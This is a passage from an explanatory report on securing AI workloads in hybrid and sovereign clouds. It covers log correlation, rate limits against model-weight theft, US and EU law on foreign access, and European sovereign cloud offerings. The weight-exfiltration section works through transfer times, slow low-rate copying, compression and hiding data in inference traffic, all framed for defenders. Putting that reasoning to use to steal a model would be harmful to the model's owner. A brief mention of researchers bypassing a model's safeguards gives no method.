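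In December 2026, the US government was partway through its move to these algorithms. Stern (2026) describes a goal, set in 2022, of ending the use of vulnerable encryption by 2035, and says that the transition speeds up in 2026. CNSA 2.0, the NSA's current list of algorithms for national security systems, requires ML-KEM-1024 for key agreement and ML-DSA-87 for signatures. VPN products should support them by 2026 and use nothing else by 2030. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists an executive order and a White House budget office memorandum on the subject from June 2026.

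A hospital does not have to follow the rules for national security systems, but it can use them when buying equipment. In November, NSA published a list of post-quantum questions for customers to ask vendors, according to its *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*. A hybrid cloud tenant should ask about each product on the path, because one old VPN gateway can leave the whole link vulnerable.

### The gap between two sets of logs

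An attack that crosses from a private site into a cloud leaves some evidence on each side. In the Storm-0501 case, a password was changed on the private network, the synchronisation account copied the change to the cloud, and an administrator account was then used to log in. Each of these events could look normal to staff who saw only one side.

NSA recommends collecting all logs in one system, where staff can search them together and set alerts. Iorga and colleagues note that this is difficult because providers use different formats and keep logs for different periods, and some records, such as those from the hypervisor, may be hard to export. Providers may also be slow to share details of an incident.

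Even complete logs from the private site and the cloud can be hard to match. The same employee may have a different account name in each system, and clocks that differ by a few minutes can make events appear in the wrong order. If the cloud keeps its logs for 30 days and the private site keeps them for a year, an investigation of a theft two months earlier will have only the private site's logs.

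A central log system is a valuable target, especially if it contains prompts. It should have separate administrator accounts, so that an intruder who takes over the cloud cannot also delete the evidence.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

IAPS names three ways for a thief to move weights out of a data center: the main network, the management network and covert channels. On any of them, the minimum time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

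time in seconds = size in bits / speed in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds. The last column shows the same model compressed to a quarter of its size.

| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
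| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

An outbound rate limit gives defenders time to stop a thief from copying the model's weights. If staff need a day to investigate an alarm, a thief copying at 100 gigabits per second finishes before anyone has read it, while one limited to 1 megabit per second has only about 1 percent of the model after a day. The limit works best on a device that the servers holding the weights cannot reconfigure, since an intruder who controls those servers could otherwise remove it.

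The limit has to apply to the combined traffic through all exits. If 20 servers can each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who uses all of them can copy a terabyte in 4.6 days. A limit on the main network also does not restrict traffic on the management network.

Compression makes the limit less effective. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and a thief may accept the slight loss of quality. An adapter for a public model is far smaller. At 1 megabit per second, a 100-megabyte adapter takes about 13 minutes to copy, so a rate limit offers little protection for many fine-tuned models.

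A thief can also copy data slowly enough to avoid triggering an alarm. Copying a terabyte in a year takes only about 0.25 megabits per second. Operators can track the total sent to each destination over months, although a thief can use many destinations. If the theft is very slow, the model may be out of date by the time the copy is complete.

Legitimate traffic sets a minimum for the limit. Suppose an inference service writes 10,000 answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second and about 4 bytes per token:

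10,000 × 50 × 4 = 2,000,000 bytes, or 16 megabits, per second

A thief who hides data in 5 percent of that traffic can send out 0.8 megabits per second, enough to copy a terabyte in 116 days. Images and video need much higher limits.

Hybrid arrangements are harder to protect because they move large files as part of normal work. If a training job sends a one-terabyte checkpoint to the private site every night, the network already allows a transfer the size of the whole model. The operator can give checkpoints their own route with a fixed destination and strictly limit all other outbound transfers. But a thief at the private site can wait for the checkpoint to arrive, so that site also needs a limit on outbound transfers.

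Rate limits are most useful for large models that run in one place and send out only text. These limits do not stop someone from removing a disk from the site or training a copy on the model's answers.

### NSA's advice on hybrid clouds

The NSA's March 2024 sheet gives general advice for any organisation that combines clouds. The right-hand column shows how each of the sheet's nine recommendations applies to AI.

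| NSA's recommendation | What it could mean for an AI workload |
|---|---|
| Set up infrastructure from one central place, using code | The same network and storage rules for training jobs on both sides |
| Keep training staff on every environment in use | Somebody who understands both the private cluster and the cloud |
| Allow only the data flows that daily business needs | Separate, approved routes for datasets, prompts and checkpoints |
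| Use encryption algorithms from NSA's approved list | Approved encryption on every link, including private circuits |
| Follow NSA and NIST guidelines when choosing an identity system | Cloud administrator accounts that do not depend on the private directory |
| Define access rules uniformly | The same people can read the weights on both sides |
| Collect logs centrally | One search covers logins, storage downloads and model requests |
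| Avoid dependence on one vendor and keep backups across environments | Encrypted checkpoints that can restart elsewhere |
| Write security and compliance rules as code | Automatic checks for public storage or missing encryption |

Some of these recommendations conflict with each other. Backups in a second cloud protect against an outage or an attacker who deletes data, as Storm-0501 did, but they give thieves another copy of the weights to steal. Central control makes settings more consistent, but it may let an attacker with one stolen login change both the private site and the public cloud. A tenant can reduce these risks by encrypting the backups with a key that neither cloud holds and by requiring two people to approve major changes.

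NSA was still offering the original version of the sheet in September 2026, and its publications list showed no replacement by early December. One of the sheet's recommendations has changed in practice, because the approved encryption list is now CNSA 2.0. In September, NSA also updated its guide to Active Directory break-ins, which is relevant to attacks like Storm-0501's.

The closest newer US guidance is the draft by Iorga and colleagues, published in August 2026. It covers combinations of private, public and hybrid clouds and identifies 23 problem areas, including identity, logging and data protection. The working group collected these from its members and did not measure how often each one leads to a breach. The draft deliberately leaves out technical instructions, so NSA's older sheet is still more practical.

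## Which governments can reach the data and the weights

A provider may hand over a tenant's data because a government orders it to, without any breach of security. The tenant's exposure depends on where the data is stored, which governments can give orders to the provider, and which can make it stop serving the tenant. A promise of data residency covers only the storage location.

Suppose the hospital that drafts discharge letters is in Germany. It keeps its patient records and its fine-tuned model in Frankfurt, on servers run by the German subsidiary of an American cloud company. The data is resident in Germany, and German and EU law apply to it. A US court may still be able to order the American parent to produce the records, and US sanctions could force the parent to close the hospital's account, wherever in Germany the servers are.

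Both risks have shaped European policy. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) reports that the Dutch government blocked an American takeover of the company that runs the country's national ID system because of US access to data. After the United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, those officials lost access to Visa, Mastercard, Amazon and Airbnb.

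### The CLOUD Act, step by step

The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 ended a court dispute over whether Microsoft had to hand over communications stored in Ireland. US courts had applied the principle behind the Act in the 1980s, when they made the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with a branch in Miami, produce records from its Caribbean branches for a drugs investigation. In *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control”*, Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020) conclude that the Act mainly confirmed what courts had already decided.

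An order for a cloud customer's data involves five steps:

1. Establish jurisdiction. A US court needs authority over the company. According to CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a law firm's white paper, the Act covers European subsidiaries of US companies and can cover European companies that sell to US customers.
2. Check the type of company. The Act applies to communication services, such as email, and to "remote computing services", which offer the public storage or processing over a network.
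3. Obtain legal process. Investigators need a warrant for recent messages, based on probable cause that the content is evidence of a crime. The statute allows weaker orders for older messages, but since a 2010 appeals court ruling prosecutors have generally obtained warrants for those too. For data held abroad, they also need approval from the Justice Department's international office.
4. Show control. The provider must disclose what is in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.
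5. Allow a challenge. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order.

The Act does not define "possession, custody, or control", so Hemmings and colleagues examined how US courts interpret the phrase in other rules. They distinguish legal control, such as a right to obtain the data, from day-to-day control. A court would almost certainly order a company with full control of both kinds to produce the data, and would probably do the same if the company had full control of only one. Courts also tend to demand more from a party to the case than from an outsider, and a cloud provider is usually an outsider.

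The Act's own procedure for challenges helps few European customers. The provider has 14 days to file a challenge, according to Bitkower and Orpett. It must reasonably believe that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the US. The UK's agreement took effect in October 2022. The EU has none, and Propp says talks that began in 2019 have stalled.

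For the German hospital, the provider would have to rely on comity, the general principle that courts should consider the interests and laws of other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* confirms that providers can still raise comity. CMS knows of no cloud provider that has tested this argument in court.

The Act does not require providers to decrypt data or to be able to do so. CMS infers that a provider without the key probably cannot be required to share the data at all. That may be too optimistic, because the provider could still hand over the encrypted files and account records showing who used the service and when.

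### A landlord without keys and a cloud with them

A colocation landlord probably falls outside the CLOUD Act. It rents out space and power, so it does not offer storage or processing to the public. It also has no right to the tenant's data and no login to the servers. A cloud provider that stores the files and manages the keys meets every part of the Act's test.

The table extends this reasoning to other arrangements. Contracts and facts differ, so the results are inferences from the statute and the case law on control.

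| Who receives the order | Control over the data | What a US order would probably produce |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation landlord without logins or keys | Almost none, although it controls doors and power | Contracts, visitor logs and camera footage, under other laws |
| GPU cloud, where the tenant encrypts files with its own key | Day-to-day control of the storage | Encrypted files and account records |
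| Public cloud that manages the keys | Day-to-day control of files and keys | Readable files, including checkpoints |
| AI company that hosts a model | Day-to-day control of any prompts it keeps | Stored prompts and answers |
| US parent of the tenant itself | Often legal control through ownership | The tenant's records, under ordinary subpoena rules |

How long an AI company keeps prompts matters because it can disclose only the data it still holds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it can investigate misuse.

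In colocation, the building's location matters more than the landlord's nationality. Police with a local search warrant can have the cage opened and remove the servers, which leaves the tenant relying on disk encryption.

A landlord may also receive orders under US surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies compel communication providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to include companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This could cover a data center landlord that holds no encryption keys. The 2024 law set Section 702 to expire in April 2026, so tenants should check which version now applies.

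### How often providers hand over data

On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that this had never happened.

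Cloud companies reply to such concerns that access is rare and that they can contest it. CMS collects their figures. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 law enforcement requests worldwide for the data of business cloud customers. It gave US authorities content that five non-US business customers had stored outside the United States. None of the five were in the EU or the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Amazon reports that its cloud business has given the US government no content that business or government customers stored outside the United States since it began counting in 2020. Providers also promise to redirect requests to the customer where possible and to disclose only the minimum.

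These figures support the claim that criminal investigators rarely take this route. However, the companies compile the figures themselves, and US law lets them report national security orders only in broad ranges. A court can also forbid a provider from telling the customer about a request. The figures are compatible with Carniaux's answer, because a low number of past requests does not guarantee none in future.

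European ownership does not remove the risk of foreign government access either. In April 2024, Canadian police obtained an order against the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, for account data linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, the UK and Australia. OVHcloud argued that the subsidiary had no access to the data and that disclosure would break French law. An Ontario judge ruled against OVHcloud in September 2025, and the company applied for judicial review. According to Propp, Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can also compel companies to produce evidence stored abroad.

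### European limits on foreign orders

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company may still be able to transfer the data on other GDPR grounds, but the foreign order alone is not one of them. A provider that receives a CLOUD Act order for the hospital's records could therefore be penalized in the United States for refusing or in Europe for complying.

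Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system meets certain conditions. For example, it must require the order to be specific and proportionate, and it must allow a court to review the provider's objections.

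Both articles give the provider an argument to use in a US court, but the court may reject it and issue an order anyway. Propp doubts that the Data Act has been effective so far.

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework separately governs the routine transfer of personal data to American companies that sign up to its rules. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the current framework, but the EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025. The court judged the framework on conditions in 2023, when the European Commission approved it, so the ruling offers little guidance on later changes in the United States. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The framework was still in force in June 2026, when the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*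 (2026) acknowledged that the framework does not remove concerns about dependence on foreign providers.

### The order that shut off two AI models

The United States can quickly cut off access to an AI service, as it showed on June 12, 2026. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals everywhere, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

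Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties in a letter to Anthropic, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said less capable models could find the same software flaws.

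The directive relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review finds the choice of that rule odd, because the directive applied to foreigners from every country.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two other changes. Commerce treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It also appears to have treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule, which the government chose not to enforce, had covered only the weights.

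The restrictions lasted less than three weeks:

- On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked for the legal and technical basis of the decision. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether Commerce had followed the required consultation process.
- On June 26, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5.
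- On June 30, the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive. Anthropic also promised the government more access to some future models before release. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was required.

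The order did not affect customers' data, and storing that data in Europe did not protect their access to the model. Fable 5 also went offline on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a German hospital using it through a Frankfurt data center would have lost access too.

### The EU's four assurance levels

Nine days before the directive, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would make protection from foreign control a condition of some public contracts. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four levels. The shares in the table are the Commission's estimates for public-sector cloud contracts, as reported by Propp.

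| Level | Main requirements | Expected share | Could a US-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU-based provider; infrastructure and customer data normally in the EU; no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government | About 70% | Probably, through an EU subsidiary, unless US reporting rules conflict |
| 2 | Staff also in the EU; measures that prevent foreign access, disruption and enforcement of foreign sanctions | About 20% | Possibly, with a largely separate European business |
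| 3 | No foreign control of the provider; staff with EU citizenship | Under 10% | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as meeting certain conditions |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or its software; stricter security certificate | About 1% | No |

Public bodies would have to buy services of at least level 1, with narrow exceptions. Governments would then assess which activities in areas such as defence, policing, energy and health need more protection, so a public hospital could need level 2 or higher. A public body could buy below the required level if no adequate alternative exists or the cost would be disproportionate.

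The Act would not directly bind private hospitals. However, the Commission could later require some private companies in critical sectors to assess their cloud providers in the same way, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data generated by the service to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. The criteria do not cover hardware, so American GPUs would not disqualify a provider. They do cover software, and at level 4 no foreign company may control how a component develops. On that wording, a provider that relies on NVIDIA's GPU driver would struggle to qualify at level 4.

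The annexes also count colocation facilities as infrastructure, so the building must be in the EU at every level, except when a level 1 customer asks otherwise. The ownership test at levels 3 and 4 covers only subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information. An American landlord without access to the servers might therefore be acceptable even at level 4.

As of December 2026, the Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file. In *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, the Irish law firm William Fry says adoption before 2027 is unlikely. Some operators already sell "sovereign" services designed to limit foreign control.

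### Whether ownership is the right test

In a separate white paper, CMS calls ownership and jurisdiction "blunt" tools that may exclude secure providers and raise costs. It points out that the United States, Singapore, Australia and the UK judge cloud services mainly on security controls. CMS would still consider ownership but give more weight to who holds the encryption keys, who has administrator access and how easily a customer can leave.

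*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that Europe should distinguish allies from adversaries. It reasons that an American company ordered to harm an ally could resist in court, while a company answerable to a hostile authoritarian government might not be able to. The brief also notes that some EU countries could give adversaries a way in.

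CMS names no sponsor for either of its papers. Propp, whose criticism is more cautious, advises companies on transatlantic digital policy. Supporters of ownership rules have interests too. OVHcloud has estimated that it needs 15 percent of Europe's public contracts to be closed to foreign competitors to reach a competitive size.

The Commission replies that sovereignty includes keeping services running as well as protecting data. Three non-European companies hold more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, and a foreign government's decision could interrupt their services even if customers hold their own keys.

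The June directive showed that customers can be cut off suddenly, even in allied countries. But ICLE is right that a European-owned cloud would not have kept Fable 5 available, because the order applied to the company that controls the model.

How the hospital obtains its model may therefore matter as much as who owns the cloud. An open-weight model on European-owned servers would have kept working through an order like the one in June, while a hosted American model would have stopped. A licensed American model running in Germany might keep working for a while, but if the vendor releases the decryption key each time the software starts, a similar order could stop the model at the next restart.

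### China's localisation rules

China's rules show that keeping data in the country can help the state access it as well as protect it. Operators of critical infrastructure must store the personal and "important" data they collect in China there, and they generally need a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Laws passed in 2021 also forbid companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

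China eased some of its data export rules in March 2024, but they remain strict for sensitive data such as health records. A company that sends such data about 10,000 or more people out of China within a year generally needs a government assessment.

These rules make it harder for foreign governments to obtain the data, but Chinese agencies can still get it under the National Intelligence Law. In 2018, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-linked operator in Guizhou and stored the encryption keys in China as well. The EU's proposal, by contrast, is meant to keep foreign governments from accessing public-sector data. The GDPR generally lets companies send personal data abroad if they provide adequate protection.

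### Whether weights count as personal data

A hospital that is not allowed to export its patient records might still want to export a model trained on them. In the EU, the rules for exporting the model depend partly on whether its weights count as personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. This is unsettled because models can memorise parts of their training data.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. In its view, the weights record relationships between fragments of words, so merely storing a model is not processing personal data. The prompts and answers can still contain personal data.

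The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a stricter position in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It says a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and authorities must examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone obtaining personal data from it, whether by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, so a publicly downloadable model may need stronger evidence of anonymity than one that stays inside a hospital.

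The Board's opinion is the safer guide because it takes memorisation into account and is meant to align authorities across the EU. The hospital's fine-tuned model is a harder case than a general model because its training set is small and confidential, and many of the letters differ only in the patient's details. The hospital would need to test whether the model reveals those details before treating the weights as anonymous.

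If the weights are personal data, copying a checkpoint to an American GPU cloud is an international transfer under the GDPR, and Article 48 applies to foreign orders for the checkpoint. Patients may then also be able to ask for their data to be removed. If the weights are anonymous, Article 32 of the Data Act can still protect them while a cloud provider holds them in the EU. The CLOUD Act does not distinguish between personal and anonymous data, so a provider that controls a readable checkpoint could receive an order for it either way.

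## How operators build sovereign cloud services

Cloud companies have responded to these legal risks with services they call "sovereign", but the designs vary widely. The weakest design only keeps data in one place. The strongest runs in the customer's own building, with no connection to the company that wrote the software.

The table lists seven designs in order of increasing separation from a foreign provider. It assumes servers without confidential computing or a similar barrier, either of which could stop the people in the second column from reading the data.

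| Design | Who could read data during processing | Who controls updates | Who could stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region lock | Foreign provider | Foreign provider | Foreign provider |
| Local staff and access approval | Local staff, with the customer's approval | Foreign provider | Foreign provider |
| Keys outside the provider's control | Foreign provider, once the key holder allows decryption | Foreign provider | Foreign provider or key holder |
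| Separate legal entity | Local subsidiary | Foreign parent writes much of the software; local staff run it | Local subsidiary, perhaps its parent |
| Foreign technology run by a local company | Local company | Foreign supplier writes them; local company checks and installs them | Local company; supplier could end updates |
| Locally owned provider | Local provider | Local provider and its suppliers | Local provider |
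| Disconnected installation | Customer's administrators | Vendor writes them; customer installs them | Customer; vendor could end updates or licences |

Real services often combine several of these designs.

### Region lock, local staff and outside keys

A region lock is a promise to keep content in the data centers the customer chooses. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has offered Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models in its Frankfurt region since June 2026, according to AWS's *Gemma 4 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The German hospital could use them there, but it would have to check where its prompts go. The Korean news report *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026) describes a routing method that automatically spreads requests over regions in several countries. AWS does not offer that method in its separate European Sovereign Cloud.

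AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says only EU residents working in the EU control the European Sovereign Cloud's day-to-day operations, including technical support and access to the data centers. AWS is gradually replacing this rule with one that requires EU citizenship.

Other services add access approval, which requires support engineers to get the customer's permission before opening its data. This prevents casual snooping and leaves a record, but a hospital whose system fails at night will probably approve the request.

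AWS says that for some services its staff have no technical means of reading customer data. It hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design of Nitro, the system that isolates its servers, and NCC Group found no mechanism for staff access. The review is useful evidence, but it does not show that every server in use matches the design.

Encryption keys held outside the cloud provider's control protect stored data. In November 2026, Eviden, the products arm of the French technology group Atos, extended its key management system to Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Begeek's *Eviden étend à Microsoft Azure sa solution de gestion souveraine* (2026). The French service CRYPT3NS similarly manages keys for Google's cloud and logs every request to decrypt data. S3NS and the defence company Thales run the key system, according to Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*. The customer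 therefore has to trust them with the keys instead of Google.

### A separate legal entity: the AWS European Sovereign Cloud

AWS opened the European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. The service has its own logins and billing, and customers need a new account to use it. A German parent company owns three subsidiaries, which employ the staff, run the infrastructure and hold the security certificates.

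Amazon still owns all four German companies. InfoQ's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud amid Questions about U.S. Legal Jurisdiction* (2026) contrasts this with China, where independent Chinese companies operate AWS's regions. One of the German companies has a five-member advisory board, but only two members have to be independent of Amazon. EU customers sign their contracts with AWS's Luxembourg company, which is not one of the four.

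AWS says its European Sovereign Cloud can run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. ITPro's *What the new AWS European Sovereign Cloud means for enterprises* reports that if communications were cut, staff in the EU would have a copy of the source code they need to maintain the service.

Those preparations would help if somebody cut a cable or blocked traffic, but they do not determine what would happen if the US government ordered Amazon to close the service. The managing directors must act in the German company's interests, but the owner of a German limited company can normally dismiss its directors. How the directors would respond to such an order is untested.

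The separation also slows repairs. InfoQ quotes an AWS engineer in the United States who cannot see their own team's service inside the sovereign cloud and has to work through a colleague there. The engineer says problems that would otherwise take a day or two to fix "can take a month". This is one engineer's account from an online forum, but it supports AWS's claim that the separation is real.

### Foreign technology run by a local company: S3NS and Bleu

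Thales owns most of S3NS, and Google is thought to hold about 20 percent (Patience, 2026, *S3NS & Sovereignty*). Its main service, PREMI3NS, runs Google's cloud software on separate equipment that Google's staff cannot access. S3NS says it would reject a request for data from the US government. An order to Google would probably produce little, because Google has no technical way to get the data on its own.

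Google still writes the software. When Google delivers a new service, S3NS trains its own staff, assesses the service's security and gets official approval before offering it to customers. This used to take about six months, and S3NS expects to shorten it to about one. It has to apply security fixes much faster, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. S3NS therefore has less time to check those fixes for anything harmful.

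If Google stopped sending updates, PREMI3NS could keep running, but it would gradually become less secure. A third-party assessment by Abilian also notes that Google decides when new technology becomes available.

Bleu, a joint venture between the French companies Orange and Capgemini, builds its sovereign cloud on Microsoft's technology. The cloud became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services. In *Le cloud Bleu est là*, Clapaud (2026) expected about a hundred by the end of the year. Bleu depends on Microsoft for its core software and updates.

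### What SecNumCloud requires

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants a qualification called SecNumCloud to cloud services that meet its standard. The current version, 3.2, has 276 requirements in 15 chapters. Most cover ordinary security, such as access control, encryption and recovery from failures.

Unlike most security certificates, the standard also requires protection against foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single non-EU shareholder may hold no more than 24 percent of the company, and all non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent. Google's reported stake in S3NS is just under the 24 percent limit.

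Qualification can take years. Free Pro, part of the French telecoms group Iliad, announced in December 2026 that its private cloud had qualified after more than two years of work (Boero, 2026, *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal*).

A qualification applies only to particular services, so a tenant should check that it covers the ones it plans to use. PREMI3NS qualified in December 2025, but in March 2026 qualification was still pending for its confidential virtual machines and its service for storing passwords and keys, which may matter most to an AI tenant.

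Patience considers SecNumCloud a substantive test, though some in the industry dismiss it as a political label. However, his firm does work for companies he writes about. The qualification is better evidence than a vendor's own use of the word "sovereign" because an outside body checks the claims, but it cannot show how a provider would behave under pressure from a foreign government.

### Locally owned providers

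A locally owned provider has no foreign parent company to give it orders. In September 2026, two French providers obtained SecNumCloud qualification, OVHcloud for a public cloud service and Numspot for an infrastructure service, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud* (2026).

A Canadian court ordered OVHcloud to produce data from servers in France and elsewhere. Propp reports that OVHcloud has publicly acknowledged complying with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. A tenant should therefore ask how the company prevents its foreign subsidiaries from accessing its qualified service. Foreign courts have less basis for such orders against a local provider that does business only in Europe.

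### Disconnected installations

In a disconnected installation, the customer runs the cloud software and the model on its own site. Staff bring in updates after checking them, and the vendor has no remote access.

In July 2026, Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral announced a "sovereign" AI offering on Azure that includes a disconnected mode. *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* (Belfiore, 2026) points out that the offering does not meet the official French definition of sovereignty. *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local* (Ducellier, 2026) says that Microsoft's on-site AI helps keep services running but leaves customers exposed to US law.

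That exposure is probably greater for updates than for data. If the hospital runs everything itself, Microsoft has no patient records to hand over. But US sanctions could stop Microsoft from renewing licences or supplying security fixes. The hospital also needs staff who can run the system without the vendor's help, and its model will become outdated unless somebody replaces it.

Servers in the customer's building are not necessarily disconnected. On December 2, 2026, Amazon made Anthropic's Claude models available in AWS AI Factories, clusters that AWS installs and operates in customers' data centers. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), prompts and answers stay inside the customer's site and AWS staff cannot read them. A US order like the one in June could still cut off the service.

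### Which GPUs and models are available

Sovereign services usually offer less AI hardware and fewer models than the main clouds. The table gives the published position for three of them.

| Service | GPUs and other AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Servers with up to eight NVIDIA L4s, added in May 2026 | Gemma 4 since September 2026; others announced in May |
| PREMI3NS | NVIDIA H100s, in groups of eight | Open models that customers install themselves; a managed service planned for the second half of 2026 |
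| AWS AI Factories | NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips | Claude, since December 2026 |

Gemma 4 reached the European Sovereign Cloud about three months after it reached Frankfurt. In May, Amazon had also announced open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI for the coming months, Fröhlich and Söldner reported in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. Those models had evidently not arrived by late September, when 최 described Gemma 4 as the first open-weight family there. Amazon Quick, an AI assistant for business data, was also missing from the list of services, according to Dina (2026) in *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop*.

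The GPUs limit which models a tenant can run by itself. Each L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, according to AWS (2026), so a server with eight has:

8 × 24 = 192 gigabytes

The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion weights, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte H100. A one-terabyte model does not, even when compressed to 250 gigabytes, but the compressed version fits on eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes in total. A small customer of PREMI3NS has to rent all eight even if it needs only one.

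PREMI3NS will not have Google's Gemini models at first, although S3NS expects to offer them eventually. In March 2026, Patience wrote that the French-owned competitors OVHcloud and Scaleway did not have a comparable managed AI platform at the SecNumCloud level. A provider's qualification may also exclude GPUs that it offers in its ordinary cloud.

### What customer-held keys protect

Customer-held keys work well against a legal order for stored records. If the hospital encrypts its discharge letters before uploading them and keeps the only key, the provider cannot hand over readable copies, regardless of who owns the provider. But training and inference need decrypted data, so the protection depends on where the data is decrypted.

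| Where the job decrypts the letters | What the cloud provider could hand over |
|---|---|
| Hospital's own servers | Encrypted files |
| Ordinary cloud server | Encrypted files, plus any readable data it copies from memory |
| Confidential virtual machine in the cloud | Encrypted files, plus readable data if somebody defeats the protection or the approved software leaks |

The first option is the safest, but the hospital then needs its own GPUs and uses the cloud only for storage.

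ICLE distinguishes orders for past data from orders that arrive before a job runs. If the hospital has finished fine-tuning and the provider kept no readable copy, a later order produces only encrypted files. An earlier order could let the provider capture the letters during the job. The hospital can refuse to release its key once it learns of an order, but a court may forbid the provider from telling the hospital.

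The job also creates new files, such as checkpoints, embeddings and logs. These can contain information from the letters, so the software has to encrypt them with the hospital's key before storing them. AWS says its inference service keeps no prompts or answers by default, but certain models may require limited retention to detect misuse.

The EU's proposed assurance levels address only part of this problem. Levels 2 to 4 rely on a European cloud security certificate that the EU has not yet adopted. According to ICLE, the draft certificate's highest grade requires keys that only the customer knows, "without exceptions". Level 4 requires that grade, but levels 2 and 3 accept a lower one that allows exceptions. Neither the levels nor the draft certificate requires protection for data during processing.

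ICLE opposes ownership rules, so it has a reason to emphasise encryption keys. Its criticism is still sound for stored data, because key custody determines what a provider can disclose. However, local ownership helps where keys cannot, which is in preventing a foreign parent company from closing the service.

### Foreign chips, firmware and models

American companies design all the GPUs in these services, including the services that French companies operate. ICLE adds that under a trade understanding with the United States, the EU is expected to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

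An export ban could prevent an operator from replacing its GPUs or adding more, though it would not switch off those already in Europe. Operators depend more continuously on firmware updates. Recent NVIDIA data center GPUs run only firmware with a valid signature, so a European operator cannot fix a flaw just by writing its own patch. Confidential computing also depends on American chip makers.

Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a hospital that has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever Google does later. For a service that must keep running during a political dispute, an older open-weight model may be a better choice than a more capable hosted one, or may at least be worth keeping ready as a backup.

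### Resilience within one country
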